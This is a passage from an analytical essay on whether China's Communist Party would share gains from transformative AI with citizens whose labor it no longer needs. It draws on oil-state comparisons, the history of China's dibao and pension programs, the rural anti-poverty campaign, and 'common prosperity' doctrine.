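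These effects are small. Moving from a fairly small ruling coalition to a fairly large one was associated with an increase of about one standard deviation in the combined score. The measure of public goods also rates how evenly services reach different political groups, so it doesn't directly show how much governments spend on people. When the analysis was limited to changes within each leader's time in office, only the findings on assembly and torture remained statistically significant.

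Long tenure is also an imperfect measure of security. A leader who has ruled for ten years can still face a coup, and every leader in the data still needed workers and soldiers. The study therefore can't rule out that a ruler with no possible rivals would loosen control. Among the leaders it covers, though, freedom tended to decline slightly as they became more established.

### Receiving income and having a claim to it

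A person can receive a large income and have no way to make sure it continues. Workers have some hold over an employer because the employer loses something when they leave. Shareholders can sell their shares or, at least where courts are independent, defend them in court. Someone who lives on a government payment depends on the government choosing to continue it. Even long-standing guarantees can end quickly. Chinese state-owned companies once gave urban workers lifetime employment and extensive welfare benefits, but according to Hanson and Gallagher, they laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001.

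Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution could make this dependence worse. A generous program could leave people materially secure but politically weaker. Governments now need taxpayers to work and cooperate. If AI supplied most government revenue and the government supported most households, citizens would depend on the state far more than it depended on them. Officials could then stop payments to people who protested, or offer larger ones in return for obedience.

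Even if public pressure won such payments, they might not last. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, poor people may be able to threaten a revolution today but not next year. A promise to keep paying them is not believable, because the rich could stop once the threat had passed. Extending the vote makes the promise more believable by giving poor people a lasting way to defend it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that the theory ignores a ruler's ability to buy off only part of the population. A government worried about unrest in Beijing and Shanghai, for example, might pay people there more than people in remote villages.

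A ruler's allies face the same problem. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that institutions for sharing power within a dictatorship work only when the dictator's allies could credibly rebel. If AI let a leader govern with fewer officials and officers, even senior Party members might lose the power to make the leader keep agreements about money.

Drago and Laine raise a related doubt about welfare states that autocrats build in response to threats of revolt. The rulers could return to repression later, and AI would make it easier for them to detect and defeat opponents. Even if a government had only a 2 percent chance of ending its payments in any given year, the payments would have about a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years.

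The Party could give citizens something closer to a legal claim on the gains from AI, for instance by putting shares in AI companies in each person's name. This would be harder to reverse than a monthly payment, because people would know exactly what they owned and would notice if they lost it. Confiscation would also be more embarrassing and perhaps more disruptive. But the Party has final authority over the courts that would have to protect the shares, so their value would still depend on future leaders choosing to respect citizens' ownership.

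## How governments that live on oil revenue treat their citizens

Some governments already get most of their money without much work from their citizens. They sell oil or another resource, mostly to foreigners, and collect little tax on what their people earn. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Ordinary citizens do badly in some of them, but in others they have free health care, subsidized housing and a good chance of a government job. Those benefits would be surprising if rulers looked after people only because they needed their labor.

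### Norway, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Equatorial Guinea

The 2023 figures below come from the UN Development Programme's table *Human Development Index and its components* (2025). Incomes are in 2021 PPP dollars.

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy (years) | Average schooling of adults (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $112,710 | 83.3 | 13.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | $71,142 | 82.9 | 13.0 |
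| Kuwait | $56,612 | 80.4 | 7.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | $50,299 | 78.7 | 11.6 |
| Oman | $36,096 | 80.0 | 11.9 |
| China | $22,029 | 78.0 | 8.0 |
| Equatorial Guinea | $12,762 | 63.7 | 8.3 |

When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts. The state saves much of its oil income in a fund that *The Intelligence Curse* values at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Oil provides only about 30 percent of Norway's government revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, so Norwegian politicians still need taxpayers as well as voters. Their record shows what a democracy can do with a windfall, but it is poor evidence of how rulers behave when they need neither taxpayers nor voters.

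Kuwait is a closer comparison for China. Its ruling family controls the government, and in 2024 the emir suspended the elected parliament. In January 2011 the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food. Foreigners, who make up about two-thirds of the population, received neither. The table covers all residents, so Kuwait's low figure for schooling partly reflects foreign workers who went to school elsewhere.

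Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of new spending in February and March 2011, soon after protesters brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. The money was for housing, unemployment benefits, higher public pay and 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. The ministry also declared all demonstrations illegal. After oil prices fell in 2014, the government cut fuel and electricity subsidies. It introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020.

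Equatorial Guinea, on the coast of central Africa, has had the same president, Teodoro Obiang, since 1979. After the country found large oil and gas reserves in the 1990s, public investment helped increase its stock of buildings, roads and machines 100-fold by 2020, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update*, a World Bank summary. Yet 57 percent of the population lived on less than $6.85 a day in 2024. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update* (2025) puts social spending that year at 1.9 percent of GDP, below the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Life expectancy is the same as in neighboring Cameroon, where income per person is less than half as high. Sri Lankans have about the same average income as Equatorial Guineans and live almost 14 years longer.

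China's life expectancy is within a year of Saudi Arabia's, though its income per person is less than half as high. A defender of the Party can reasonably say that China has never resembled Equatorial Guinea. But China reached that life expectancy while its government needed healthy workers.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

If oil money keeps autocrats in power, citizens are less likely to gain the right to vote, which they could use to defend their share. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries.

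*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) is the best-known challenge to this view. Oil states may differ from other countries in ways that are hard to measure, such as their history before oil, and those differences could explain why they are less democratic. To avoid this problem, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, greater resource wealth went with less democracy in eight, more democracy in 19, and neither in the rest. They concluded that resource wealth does not generally make countries less democratic.

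Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then took over the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

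Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil states only against their own past. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more, so oil may have limited democratization in the states that produce it.

Their estimates are imprecise. A rise of $2,618 in yearly oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the break came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They accept that they cannot prove that government control of the profits caused the change. But the timing fits, and other studies using different methods have similar findings. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, used data from 166 countries and found that dependence on resources makes an autocracy less likely to democratize. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* examines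 36 countries whose output fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic, and the group's gains exceeded the general trend.

Not everyone accepts this. Brooks and Kurtz write in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, trace the threats to democracy in Guyana, a new oil producer, to ethnic division and winner-take-all elections rather than to oil. The most defensible reading is only that oil money helps existing autocracies survive when the government controls that money.

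China meets both conditions, since it is already an autocracy and the Party could tax, buy or take over any company that earned large profits from AI. The windfall might not make the Party harsher. Caselli and Tesei find in *Resource windfalls, political regimes* that windfalls make moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic but have almost no effect on deeply entrenched ones, which probably include China. But nothing in this research suggests that AI revenue would lead the Party to give citizens more power.

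Most studies of health and schooling find worse results in countries with more oil, but many compare oil states with other countries at the same income level. Oil raises measured income directly, so these studies compare a poor country that struck oil with countries that took generations to build their schools and hospitals. A few studies adjust only for what a country was like before it had oil, and these find that people were better off with it.

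These comparisons answer different questions about AI. AI could make people in China healthier and richer than they would be without it, even if they received far less than the country's new income would allow.

### Why some autocrats share

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same oil income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) ask why the two countries used it so differently. In 1971, 159 of every thousand children born in Oman died young, compared with 263 in Equatorial Guinea. By 2010, the number had fallen to 9 in Oman and 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

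Oman's first years of oil looked more like Equatorial Guinea's. Sultan Said spent 75 percent of his 1968 budget on defense, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people. A rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar became openly Marxist and set out to free the whole country. A second group began to organize young people in the north. In July 1970, when the second group attacked the army in the north, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

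Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. British records show that he and his advisers thought development would prevent a revolution. Oil paid for both welfare and the army, so he did not have to choose between them. He had defeated the rebels by 1976, but the government has continued to provide generous services since.

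To see whether this happened elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog looked for countries where a mass movement seriously threatened the central government. They compared each one with a weighted mix of countries that had followed a similar path but faced no such movement. In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher over the 15 years after the threat began, and access to health care and basic education became more equal. Oil-poor countries showed no consistent improvement, presumably because their rulers couldn't afford it. Separatist movements brought no consistent benefit either, since better national services do little for people who want to secede. Repression increased in all of these cases.

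There are few oil states, and threats do not arise at random. Movements that frighten rulers might be most common where people were already demanding schools and clinics. Even so, the Omani records show the ruler's reasons directly, which statistics rarely can. The result also explains Equatorial Guinea fairly well. The best-known attempt to remove Obiang was a 2004 plot by foreign mercenaries, and building clinics for citizens would not have prevented it.

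Fear of revolution has produced welfare in democracies too. *Reforming to Survive*, a book on the origins of social policy, quotes the Conservative minister who defended Norway's old-age pensions in 1923 as "policy aimed at the preservation of society". In *The Autocratic Welfare State*, Knutsen and Rasmussen (2017) use data from 140 countries going back to the 1880s to show that autocracies are as likely as democracies to have pension programs, but that their programs cover fewer people. They argue that autocratic rulers aim pensions at the groups they most need, and that a pension program makes a promise of future money more believable than a one-time gift does. Autocracies with pension programs were less likely to collapse.

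*Coercive Distribution* (Albertus, Fenner and Slater 2018) argues that autocrats often distribute wealth before anyone forces them to. Giving people land, jobs and benefits weakens rival elites who might otherwise have supplied them, and makes ordinary people dependent on the state. An autocrat therefore has a reason to pay even people whose work has no value. This is less comforting than performance legitimacy, because the payments work best when people fear losing them.

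How much a ruler shares may also matter. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that passing on large shares of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while small shares can trigger it. A government that gave its citizens a token payment from AI might therefore face more conflict than one that gave them a large share.

The Party faces no organized mass movement that could replace it, and it works hard to prevent one. In 2018, when Marxist students from leading universities supported factory workers trying to form a union in Shenzhen, the police detained many of them. In Eibl and Hertog's data, left-wing movements are the kind that led oil states to expand welfare. By their account, stopping such movements early also removes one of the main pressures on the Party to share. That pressure could return if AI put many people out of work while the Party still relied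 on human police, and Oman's example suggests that welfare programs begun in such a period might last.

Welfare would at least be easy to administer, because China already has schools, hospitals and pension offices in every province, whereas Oman had to build a civil service almost from nothing. But China lacks the courts, newspapers and elections free of government control that protected Norway's oil windfall.

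### Revenue per citizen and the people left out

Generosity is cheap for rulers with a lot of oil and few citizens. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens. Saudi Arabia has more than ten times as many, and has had to cut back when oil prices fell. But a small population doesn't guarantee generosity, as Equatorial Guinea shows. It has only 1.7 million people, according to the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea*.

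China, with 1.4 billion people, is at the opposite extreme. Matching Oman's $8,000 a person would take about $11 trillion a year, more than half of China's present output. No Chinese government could pay that from a single industry today. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same sum would be less than 6 percent of output, and the size of the population would no longer be much of an obstacle.

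The Gulf states also save money by restricting citizenship. About nine-tenths of the people in the United Arab Emirates and two-fifths of those in Saudi Arabia are foreigners. They do most private-sector work, rarely become citizens, and usually have to leave when their jobs end, so the state seldom supports them in old age.

Gulf citizens may therefore be the closest existing parallel to people in an economy run by AI. Oil funds most government spending, foreigners do much of the work, and citizens still live well. This is evidence against any version of the labor-dependence objection that says rulers always neglect people whose work they don't need. Migrants also complicate the objection. Gulf economies depend heavily on their labor, but governments give them little, since being useful protects people only if they are hard to replace or can refuse to work.

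These governments can also change who counts as a citizen. Since 2024, Kuwait has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

China has very few foreign residents, so excluding them would save almost nothing. Machines could do the work that migrants do in the Gulf, without adding to pension costs. To limit the cost of sharing, the Party would have to exclude some of its own citizens, and the hukou system already lets it offer different benefits to different citizens.

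### Where AI would differ from oil

Oil states depend on people more than their budgets suggest, because they need workers to run the wells and ports and soldiers who will obey. In 1975, Qaboos still spent 45 percent of a much larger budget on defense and security. A ruler with autonomous weapons might not need to build schools to end a rebellion, so the generous oil states are probably too hopeful a guide on this point.

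Oil also runs out or loses its value. The IMF's *Third Review Under the Staff Monitored Program* (2026) describes how a long decline in oil and gas production is straining Equatorial Guinea's public finances. Governments that expect their oil income to fall have a reason to develop other industries, which need educated workers. *The Intelligence Curse* links Saudi Arabia's recent reforms in how it treats women to its effort to rely less on oil. Income from AI would not run out in the same way, so rulers would not have this reason to prepare their citizens for other work.

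Transformative AI could produce far more income than oil does, which supports the development argument. But Equatorial Guinea shows that rulers may not share wealth even when they can easily afford to. Decent clinics would have cost only a small part of the country's oil income at the height of the boom.

Small oil states also answer to foreign powers that can help remove or restore their rulers, whereas no outside government could do either in China. Britain helped to replace the Omani sultan who would not spend, and an American-led army restored Kuwait's ruling family in 1991.

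The pattern in oil states may not apply to other income that requires little work from citizens. When Eibl and Hertog replaced oil with other minerals or foreign aid in their analysis, threats to the ruler no longer led to better welfare. This may be only because the sums were much smaller.

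## How the Party treated Chinese citizens whose labor was not in demand

China has large groups of people who can no longer work or whose work the state could do without. Their treatment is the closest test within China of the labor-dependence objection. If the Party shared wealth only because it needed people's work, these groups should have received very little. If it also feared unrest, those who could organize protests should have received more than those who could not. If its leaders cared about citizens for their own sake, even those who could not organize protests should have received a decent income.

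The test is imperfect because these people lived in an economy that still needed most workers. Many had relatives with jobs, and someone who lost a good job could often find a worse one. The state was also much poorer, especially in the 1990s, than it would be with transformative AI.

### State workers who lost their jobs

By the mid-1990s, many of the state-owned companies that had promised urban workers lifetime jobs were losing money to private, rural and foreign competitors. The Party kept the largest and encouraged local governments to sell, merge or close many of the others.

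The usual figure of about 30 million layoffs covers only state companies. The political scientist Dorothy Solinger (2017), in *Manipulating China's "Minimum Livelihood Guarantee"*, cites a broader count by Athar Hussain that also includes collectively owned companies, public institutions and government offices. Hussain puts the loss at as many as 68.9 million jobs between 1994 and 2003. Many of the workers were over 35 and had missed years of school during the Cultural Revolution, so they had little to offer other employers. *The Precarity of Layoffs and State Compensation* estimates that the resulting poverty affected perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the urban population, including the workers' dependents.

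The state gained when these workers left, since companies no longer had to support people they considered surplus. At first it relied on the companies to help the workers. From 1998, a company that cut jobs had to run a re-employment center, which offered training and paid a living allowance and insurance contributions for up to three years. The company was supposed to share the cost with the government and social insurance funds, but many companies were nearly bankrupt, and some workers received their allowance late or not at all.

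The minimum living allowance (dibao) began as a response to protests. Workers in the industrial Northeast were already protesting against job losses in the early 1990s, according to Solinger, who draws partly on William Hurst's *The Chinese Worker After Socialism* (2009). Shanghai's leaders created dibao to prevent similar protests in their city. Other cities copied it, and in 1999 the central government issued national rules. An official at the ministry in charge wrote that the program would help the reform of state companies to proceed "without incident".

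The protests continued, so in 2001 the premier, Zhu Rongji, ordered a survey of laid-off workers that involved some 800,000 officials. It found that payments were too small and reached far too few people. Spending on dibao rose from 1.5 billion yuan in 1999 to 10.9 billion in 2002, and the number of urban recipients rose from 2.8 million to 20.6 million. Even then the program cost less than 0.1 percent of GDP.

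As the protests died down, the dibao program became less generous relative to urban incomes. Disputes at state companies made up over 37 percent of recorded unrest in 2003 but only 6 to 8 percent in 2010–12, according to research by Lynette Ong that Solinger cites. The average urban dibao line, the income below which a household qualifies, fell from 21 percent of average urban income in 2003 to 16 percent in 2011. The average payment still rose in absolute terms, from 65 yuan a month per person in 2004 to 286 yuan in 2014.

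Solinger's explanation that leaders acted out of fear is fairly convincing because the officials who designed the program wrote openly about stability. The timing alone wouldn't prove it. The government had more money each year, and many of the workers eventually retired or found other jobs, which would have reduced both the protests and the need for aid.

The layoffs refute the simplest version of the labor-dependence objection, that the Party gives nothing to people whose work it does not want. They are much more consistent with a version in which the Party also gives to people because it fears unrest, but automated policing could weaken that fear.

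### Old people in the countryside

Old farmers were much less likely to organize protests in the cities. Many still grow food, but the government collects almost no revenue from their work. In 2009 the government began a national rural pension with a minimum of 55 yuan a month, and by 2020 almost all eligible rural people had one. The same scheme now covers city residents who have never had a formal job. About 180 million people receive a pension from it.

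The government raised the minimum monthly pension by 20 yuan in 2025 and by another 20 in 2026, to 163 yuan (about $24). *Investing in people, in Rmb20 instalments*, an essay in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, calculates that the minimum would take about 42 years to reach 1,000 yuan at this pace. The average payment under this scheme in 2025 was 287 yuan a month, including what people had saved in their own accounts. Retired urban employees received 3,498 yuan, about 12 times as much.

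A Peking University survey of 18,160 people between 2021 and 2023 shows the gap between typical pensioners. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国居民养老金中位数每月仅125元人民币* (2026) reported the results for those aged 60 and over.

| Pension scheme | Median per month | Average per month | Recipients in their 60s who had worked in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural residents and city residents without formal jobs | 125 yuan | 346 yuan | Nearly 60% |
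| Company employees | 3,000 yuan | 3,300 yuan | About 20% |
| Government and public institutions | 4,500 yuan | 4,575 yuan | Not reported |

Few people could live on the rural pension alone. Older rural residents spend about $80 a month on routine expenses, according to The Star's *A rare debate about inequality* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. The government's own minimum income standard, the dibao line, is much higher than the pension. In the northeastern province of Heilongjiang, the 2026 rural line is 632 yuan a month, according to dbw.cn's *Increasing Benefits for Urban and Rural Residents* (2026). Caixin Global's *How to Fix China's Rural Pension Crisis* (2025) reports that old people in the countryside fall ill 40 percent more often than those in cities and pay more of their own medical costs.

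Defenders of the system point out that urban employees and their employers pay far more into it. Critics answer that farmers contributed in other ways, because the state used to buy their grain cheaply and tax their land. This argument became unusually public at the annual meeting of China's legislature in March 2026. Guo Fenglian, a village leader whom Mao once praised as a model worker, called the small increase "just too unfair to farmers" and described people in their eighties and nineties still working in the fields.

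Some legislators wanted farmers to receive pensions of 500 yuan a month. One calculated that paying this to farmers over 70 would cost less than 1 percent of the general government budget. Wu, in *China's rural pensions in focus as lawmakers fight for farmers' fair share*, reports proposals to raise the money from state assets and new taxes. The finance minister said at a separate event that revenue was under pressure. Neither the government's annual report nor the new five-year plan promised a large pension increase, according to Pekingnology's *China's Farmers' Pensions and the Politics of Waiting* (2026).

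The gap in yuan between urban and rural pensions grew in 2025, although rural pensions rose by a larger percentage. The minimum rural pension rose 16 percent, while urban retirees got 2 percent, their smallest increase on record, according to Caixin Global's *China's Retiree Pension Hike for 2025 Is the Smallest on Record* (2025). Two percent of an urban pension of about 3,500 yuan is 70 yuan, which is more than the rural increase.

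The low rural pension supports the labor-dependence objection, but the urban pensions complicate it. Retired city workers no longer produce anything for the state either, yet its pension scheme for them paid out 4.9 percent of GDP in 2019, according to the World Bank. The rural scheme had more recipients but cost 0.3 percent of GDP.

One explanation is that an urban pension is part of what the state and employers offer in return for decades of work, and breaking that promise would alarm people who are still working. Another is that urban retirees can protest, as thousands did in Wuhan in early 2023 over cuts to their medical benefits. Either way, the Party has kept expensive promises to people after they stopped working, which is mildly encouraging for those who already have formal jobs when AI arrives. But under today's rules, young people who never got a formal job because of AI would belong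 to the same pension scheme as the farmers.

The government has also justified raising rural pensions as a way to help households consume more, a reason unrelated to labor. An official gave this reason for the planned 2026 increase, according to Wang (2025). Economists who want much higher pensions also argue that they would raise consumption, since poor old people spend almost everything they receive. So far, the government has made only small increases for this reason.

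### Who receives dibao

Under the 1999 rules, anyone with a low enough income could receive dibao, whether or not they were able to work, but many poor people did not get it. By the mid-2000s, 7.7 percent of registered urban residents had incomes below their city's dibao line, but the program served under 4 percent of the urban population, and about 40 percent of those it served were not eligible.

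Officials later began to exclude people who could work from the dibao allowance. In 2012 the State Council told local governments to find jobs for them instead of paying them, and to concentrate on people who were seriously ill, disabled or destitute. A community official in Wuhan told Solinger that people under 50 who were able to work could no longer get dibao, even if they failed to find a job. Under a 2014 regulation, if every adult in a household was able to work but none had a job, the local government had to make sure that one of them got work, rather than give the family an allowance.

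Solinger and her assistants interviewed nearly 100 recipient households in eight cities between 2007 and 2013. Community leaders chose the households and usually listened in, so people may have held back complaints. The World Bank nevertheless confirms that local rules shut out most people who can work, even if their incomes are below the minimum. The number of urban recipients fell from 23.5 million in 2009 to 8.6 million in 2019, though rising incomes probably explain part of the decline.

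China's Dibao welfare program now largely excludes people who are healthy and willing to work but can't find a job, on the assumption that they can get work if they try. Of China's current welfare rules, this one fits transformative AI worst, because AI could leave hundreds of millions of people in that position. The Party could change the rule once the assumption was plainly false, but Solinger found that even in the early 2010s people sometimes couldn't find work, and local officials applied the rule anyway.

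The Party has been more generous to people who can't work at all. A separate program called tekun supports those who have no income, no ability to work and no relatives to look after them. In 2019 it paid 4.7 million people an average of 727 yuan a month, compared with 272 yuan for rural dibao. These people are also very unlikely to lead a protest, so the payments are good evidence that the Party sometimes helps people for reasons other than needing their labor or fearing unrest. The payments are also cheap, at 0.04 percent of GDP.

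### Aid as a means of control

Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020) that dibao became a tool for keeping order. The police and local officials keep lists of "targeted populations", people they regard as likely to cause trouble, such as former prisoners. According to Pan, leaders' anxiety about unrest began to shape welfare policy around the turn of the century, and officials started giving these people priority for dibao.

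Officials regularly visit dibao recipients to check whether they still qualify, and can see who else is in the home and what the recipients are doing. People who depend on the payment also have a reason not to offend the officials. Pan calls this "repressive assistance". Officials are often willing to bargain, according to *Buying time*, a review of Pan's book in China Books Review. Someone who poses a small threat to order may receive money instead of a prison sentence.

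Pan used a nationally representative survey and local announcements about dibao to test whether this works. In the chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance*, Pan finds that the aid may not reduce protest and similar activity among targeted people on average, but does deter some of them from particular activities. According to USC's *Jennifer Pan on China's Welfare Program for the Urban Poor*, the practice also makes the government look less competent and can provoke unrest among people who were refused aid.

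Pan's argument that officials give priority to people on police lists does not imply that most of the tens of millions of dibao recipients are troublemakers, and the rules since 2012 have favored people who are sick or disabled. But the argument weakens dibao as evidence of generosity, because officials who wanted only to relieve poverty would have no reason to favor someone on a police list over an equally poor neighbor.

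Better surveillance could allow the state to spend less on the general population. Xu (2020) argues that a dictator who can't tell opponents from loyal citizens has to keep the whole population fairly content. Once the dictator can identify opponents, arresting them costs less than keeping everyone content. Xu tested this by comparing changes in Chinese counties that installed digital surveillance systems with changes in counties that had not yet installed them. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists, and provide fewer public goods.

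The comparison assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Counties expecting trouble might have bought the systems first, which could explain some of the extra arrests. Still, the comparison is direct evidence from China for one of the more worrying predictions about AI, that a government able to monitor its whole population would have less reason to share economic gains with it.

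### Migrants without a local hukou

Rural migrants' household registration (hukou) still limits their access to public services in the cities where they work, even though factories and building sites depended on their labor. The labor-dependence objection would seem to imply that they would be treated generously.

Only 17 percent of migrant workers had unemployment insurance in 2017, according to the World Bank. Migrants who lose their jobs and fall below the city's income line for dibao, the minimum income guarantee, usually get little or nothing from the city, because dibao requires local registration. They could go home and apply there, but the rural line is lower, and healthy adults would probably be turned down because they can work.

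Migrants who lost work have often relied on their families' land. After the financial crisis closed export factories in late 2008, Chen Xiwen, a senior official for rural policy, estimated that about 20 million migrants had lost their jobs and gone home. Most could find work again within a year or so as the economy recovered.

Competition among employers raised migrants' wages but did not bring them equal public services. The labor-dependence objection therefore explains wages better than public benefits. If AI took over migrants' jobs, they would lose those wages and have a weaker claim to public support than city workers.

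### The campaign against rural poverty

The optimists' strongest evidence is the anti-poverty campaign of 2013 to 2020. The Party spent heavily on remote villagers who were still poor, many of them old or sick, although their absence would hardly have affected the national economy.

Earlier programs had directed money to poor counties or villages, where richer households often took much of the benefit. This one tried to find each poor household. The statistics bureau estimated that about 100 million people were still poor and gave each province a quota. About 800,000 officials then went to the villages to register them. Few villages had reliable records of income, so the officials also looked at houses and possessions. They missed some poor families and included others that did not need help, and the government ordered further checks.

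The central government held local Party leaders personally responsible for results. By early 2020 it had also sent 2.9 million officials from cities and state companies to live in the villages. The officials drew up a plan for each household, which could include a job, training, a better house, medical care, a move to another area or, where necessary, cash. The government also built or improved 1.1 million kilometers of rural roads.

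Special anti-poverty funds totaled nearly 1.6 trillion yuan over the eight years, or about 2,000 yuan a year for each of the 100 million people. That is roughly twice the minimum rural pension in 2019. In 2020 these funds were 0.35 percent of GDP. Official estimates that include loans and aid from richer provinces put that year's total at up to 1 percent of GDP.

Most of the campaign's effort still went into making people productive. In 2020, Yuanzhou, a poor district in the northwest, received 61.6 million yuan from its partners in Fujian, a rich coastal province, up from 5 million in 2012. Some of the help was factory jobs in Fujian, where almost 3,000 people from Yuanzhou went to work in the first eleven months of 2020. Each could collect a bonus of 13,500 yuan after six months. Labor-saving AI would make this part of the campaign impossible to repeat.

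### Whether the campaign worked and the gains lasted

Extreme poverty, as officially defined, had almost vanished by the end of the campaign. The campaign's contribution is harder to determine, because incomes were rising anyway and local officials had strong reasons to report success.

According to the World Bank, the data needed for a robust evaluation of the anti-poverty campaign are not available. Much of the money was outside the government budget, and there are few records of where it went. A background paper by Freije-Rodriguez and Zhao compared provinces from 2010 to 2017 and found that a 10 percent increase in anti-poverty funds per poor person reduced the poverty rate by between 0.16 and 0.77 percent, which is a small effect. The paper could not identify which parts of the campaign worked or include the subsidized loans.

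The government seems to have taken the risk of a relapse seriously, since it extended support by five years for households that had left poverty. Rural incomes have also continued to grow. The ratio of urban to rural incomes fell from 2.56 in 2020 to 2.31 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's urban-rural income gap narrows* (2026). But rural averages cover everyone in the countryside, so they could have improved even if some of the families in the campaign became poor again. A stricter test will come now that the five years are over. A new national plan for 2026–30 promises higher rural incomes and better access to services, according to China Daily's *Plan aims to raise rural incomes over next five years* (2026).

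### Why the Party spent the money

Xi may simply have wanted to end rural poverty. As a teenager he spent several years working in a poor village in Shaanxi, and he started the campaign soon after taking power. Earlier leaders had run national programs for poor areas since the 1980s, so the commitment did not depend entirely on him.

The Party also had a deadline, because it had promised to build a "moderately prosperous society" by its hundredth anniversary in July 2021. It could hardly celebrate while tens of millions of people were officially destitute, and spending rose sharply from 2016 as the date approached. The deadline explains why the Party hurried better than it explains why the Party chose this goal, though, and the five further years of support after it suggest that leaders wanted more than to announce success.

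Concern for stability probably mattered in some places. Several of the poorest regions, including Tibet and southern Xinjiang, have large ethnic minority populations whose loyalty the Party doubts, and sending officials to live in villages strengthened its presence there. But the campaign also helped scattered farmers in the mountains of central China, who posed little threat to stability.

The most plausible explanation is that leaders cared about ending extreme poverty and also wanted credit for it. Neither motive requires the state to need poor people's labor, so the campaign is evidence for the development argument and against the view that the Party spends on people only when they are profitable or dangerous.

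But the same leaders left rural pensions very low. Raising the average monthly pension from 287 to 500 yuan for all 180 million recipients would cost about 460 billion yuan a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of GDP, which is close to the share spent on the anti-poverty funds in 2020. If concern for poor villagers had been enough to justify the anti-poverty campaign, it should also have justified a much larger pension.

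Fiscal caution explains some of the difference. A campaign can end, but pensions are politically hard to cut, and the number of old people is growing. Pekingnology adds that the Chinese state is comfortable with visible spending that it can easily direct, such as hospitals or subsidies for new appliances, but distrusts cash that people can spend as they like. Regular payments to people who had lost their jobs to AI would be permanent and in cash, so they would resemble the pension more than the campaign.

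## Common prosperity in speeches and in budgets

The Party calls its doctrine on dividing wealth common prosperity. Leaders who believed in it would have a reason to share the gains from AI even if they no longer needed workers. Because leaders can promise to share without doing so, taxes and public spending are better evidence of what they believe than speeches are.

### From Mao's collectives to Xi's speeches

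The phrase "common prosperity" entered Party documents in 1953, under Mao, and meant that peasants would escape poverty together by farming collectively. Deng kept the goal but said that some people and regions could get rich first and would then help the others. In 1985 he added that if reform split the country into rich and poor, it would have failed. Inequality kept rising for more than twenty years, but the Party never declared the reforms a failure.

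Xi made "common prosperity" a major slogan with a speech on 17 August 2021. In the official English text, *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (Xi 2022), he promised smaller gaps in income and consumption by 2025, fair access to basic public services by 2035, and common prosperity more or less complete by mid-century. He ruled out making everyone equally rich.

Xi called common prosperity an essential requirement of socialism, and said it would strengthen the foundations of the Party's long-term rule and prevent the social division he saw in other countries. He also gave an economic reason: high-quality growth needs highly skilled workers, and China could become more productive only by raising people's incomes and skills. Transformative AI would remove the economic reason, but not necessarily the others.

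Outside analysts were unsure what the speech would mean in practice. LSE IDEAS's *Decoding China's Common Prosperity Drive* (2022) found no clear road map in the speech. The Asia Society Policy Institute (ASPI, 2022) saw the campaign mainly as a political strategy to strengthen the Party's legitimacy, limit the power of big private companies and increase Xi's personal authority.

### Three kinds of distribution

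Party economists divide the distribution of income into three parts. Primary distribution is what people earn in the market, such as a nurse's salary. Secondary distribution is what the government changes through taxes, social insurance and benefits, such as pensions. Tertiary distribution is charity, such as a billionaire's gift to a school.

Cai Fang, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in the December 2025 issue of Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, that the government should treat measures of inequality as explicit targets. Jia (2025) translated the article in *Cai Fang on Beijing's income equality playbook*. By the usual standards Cai cites, a fairly equal society has a Gini index below 40 and urban incomes less than twice as high as rural ones. In 2024, China's Gini index was 46.5 and its urban incomes were 2.34 times as high as rural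 ones. Cai doubts that better wages alone could bring the Gini index below 40, so taxes and benefits would have to do more. He admits that charity is too small to change the distribution much.

Workers' share of primary income rose from 49.1 percent in 2007 to 53.6 percent in 2023. Cai credits persistent labor shortages, which changed both relative prices and the government's priorities. His explanation, published in the Party's own journal, is very close to the labor-dependence objection. He expects the spread of AI to worsen urban inequality unless the government protects workers and redistributes more.

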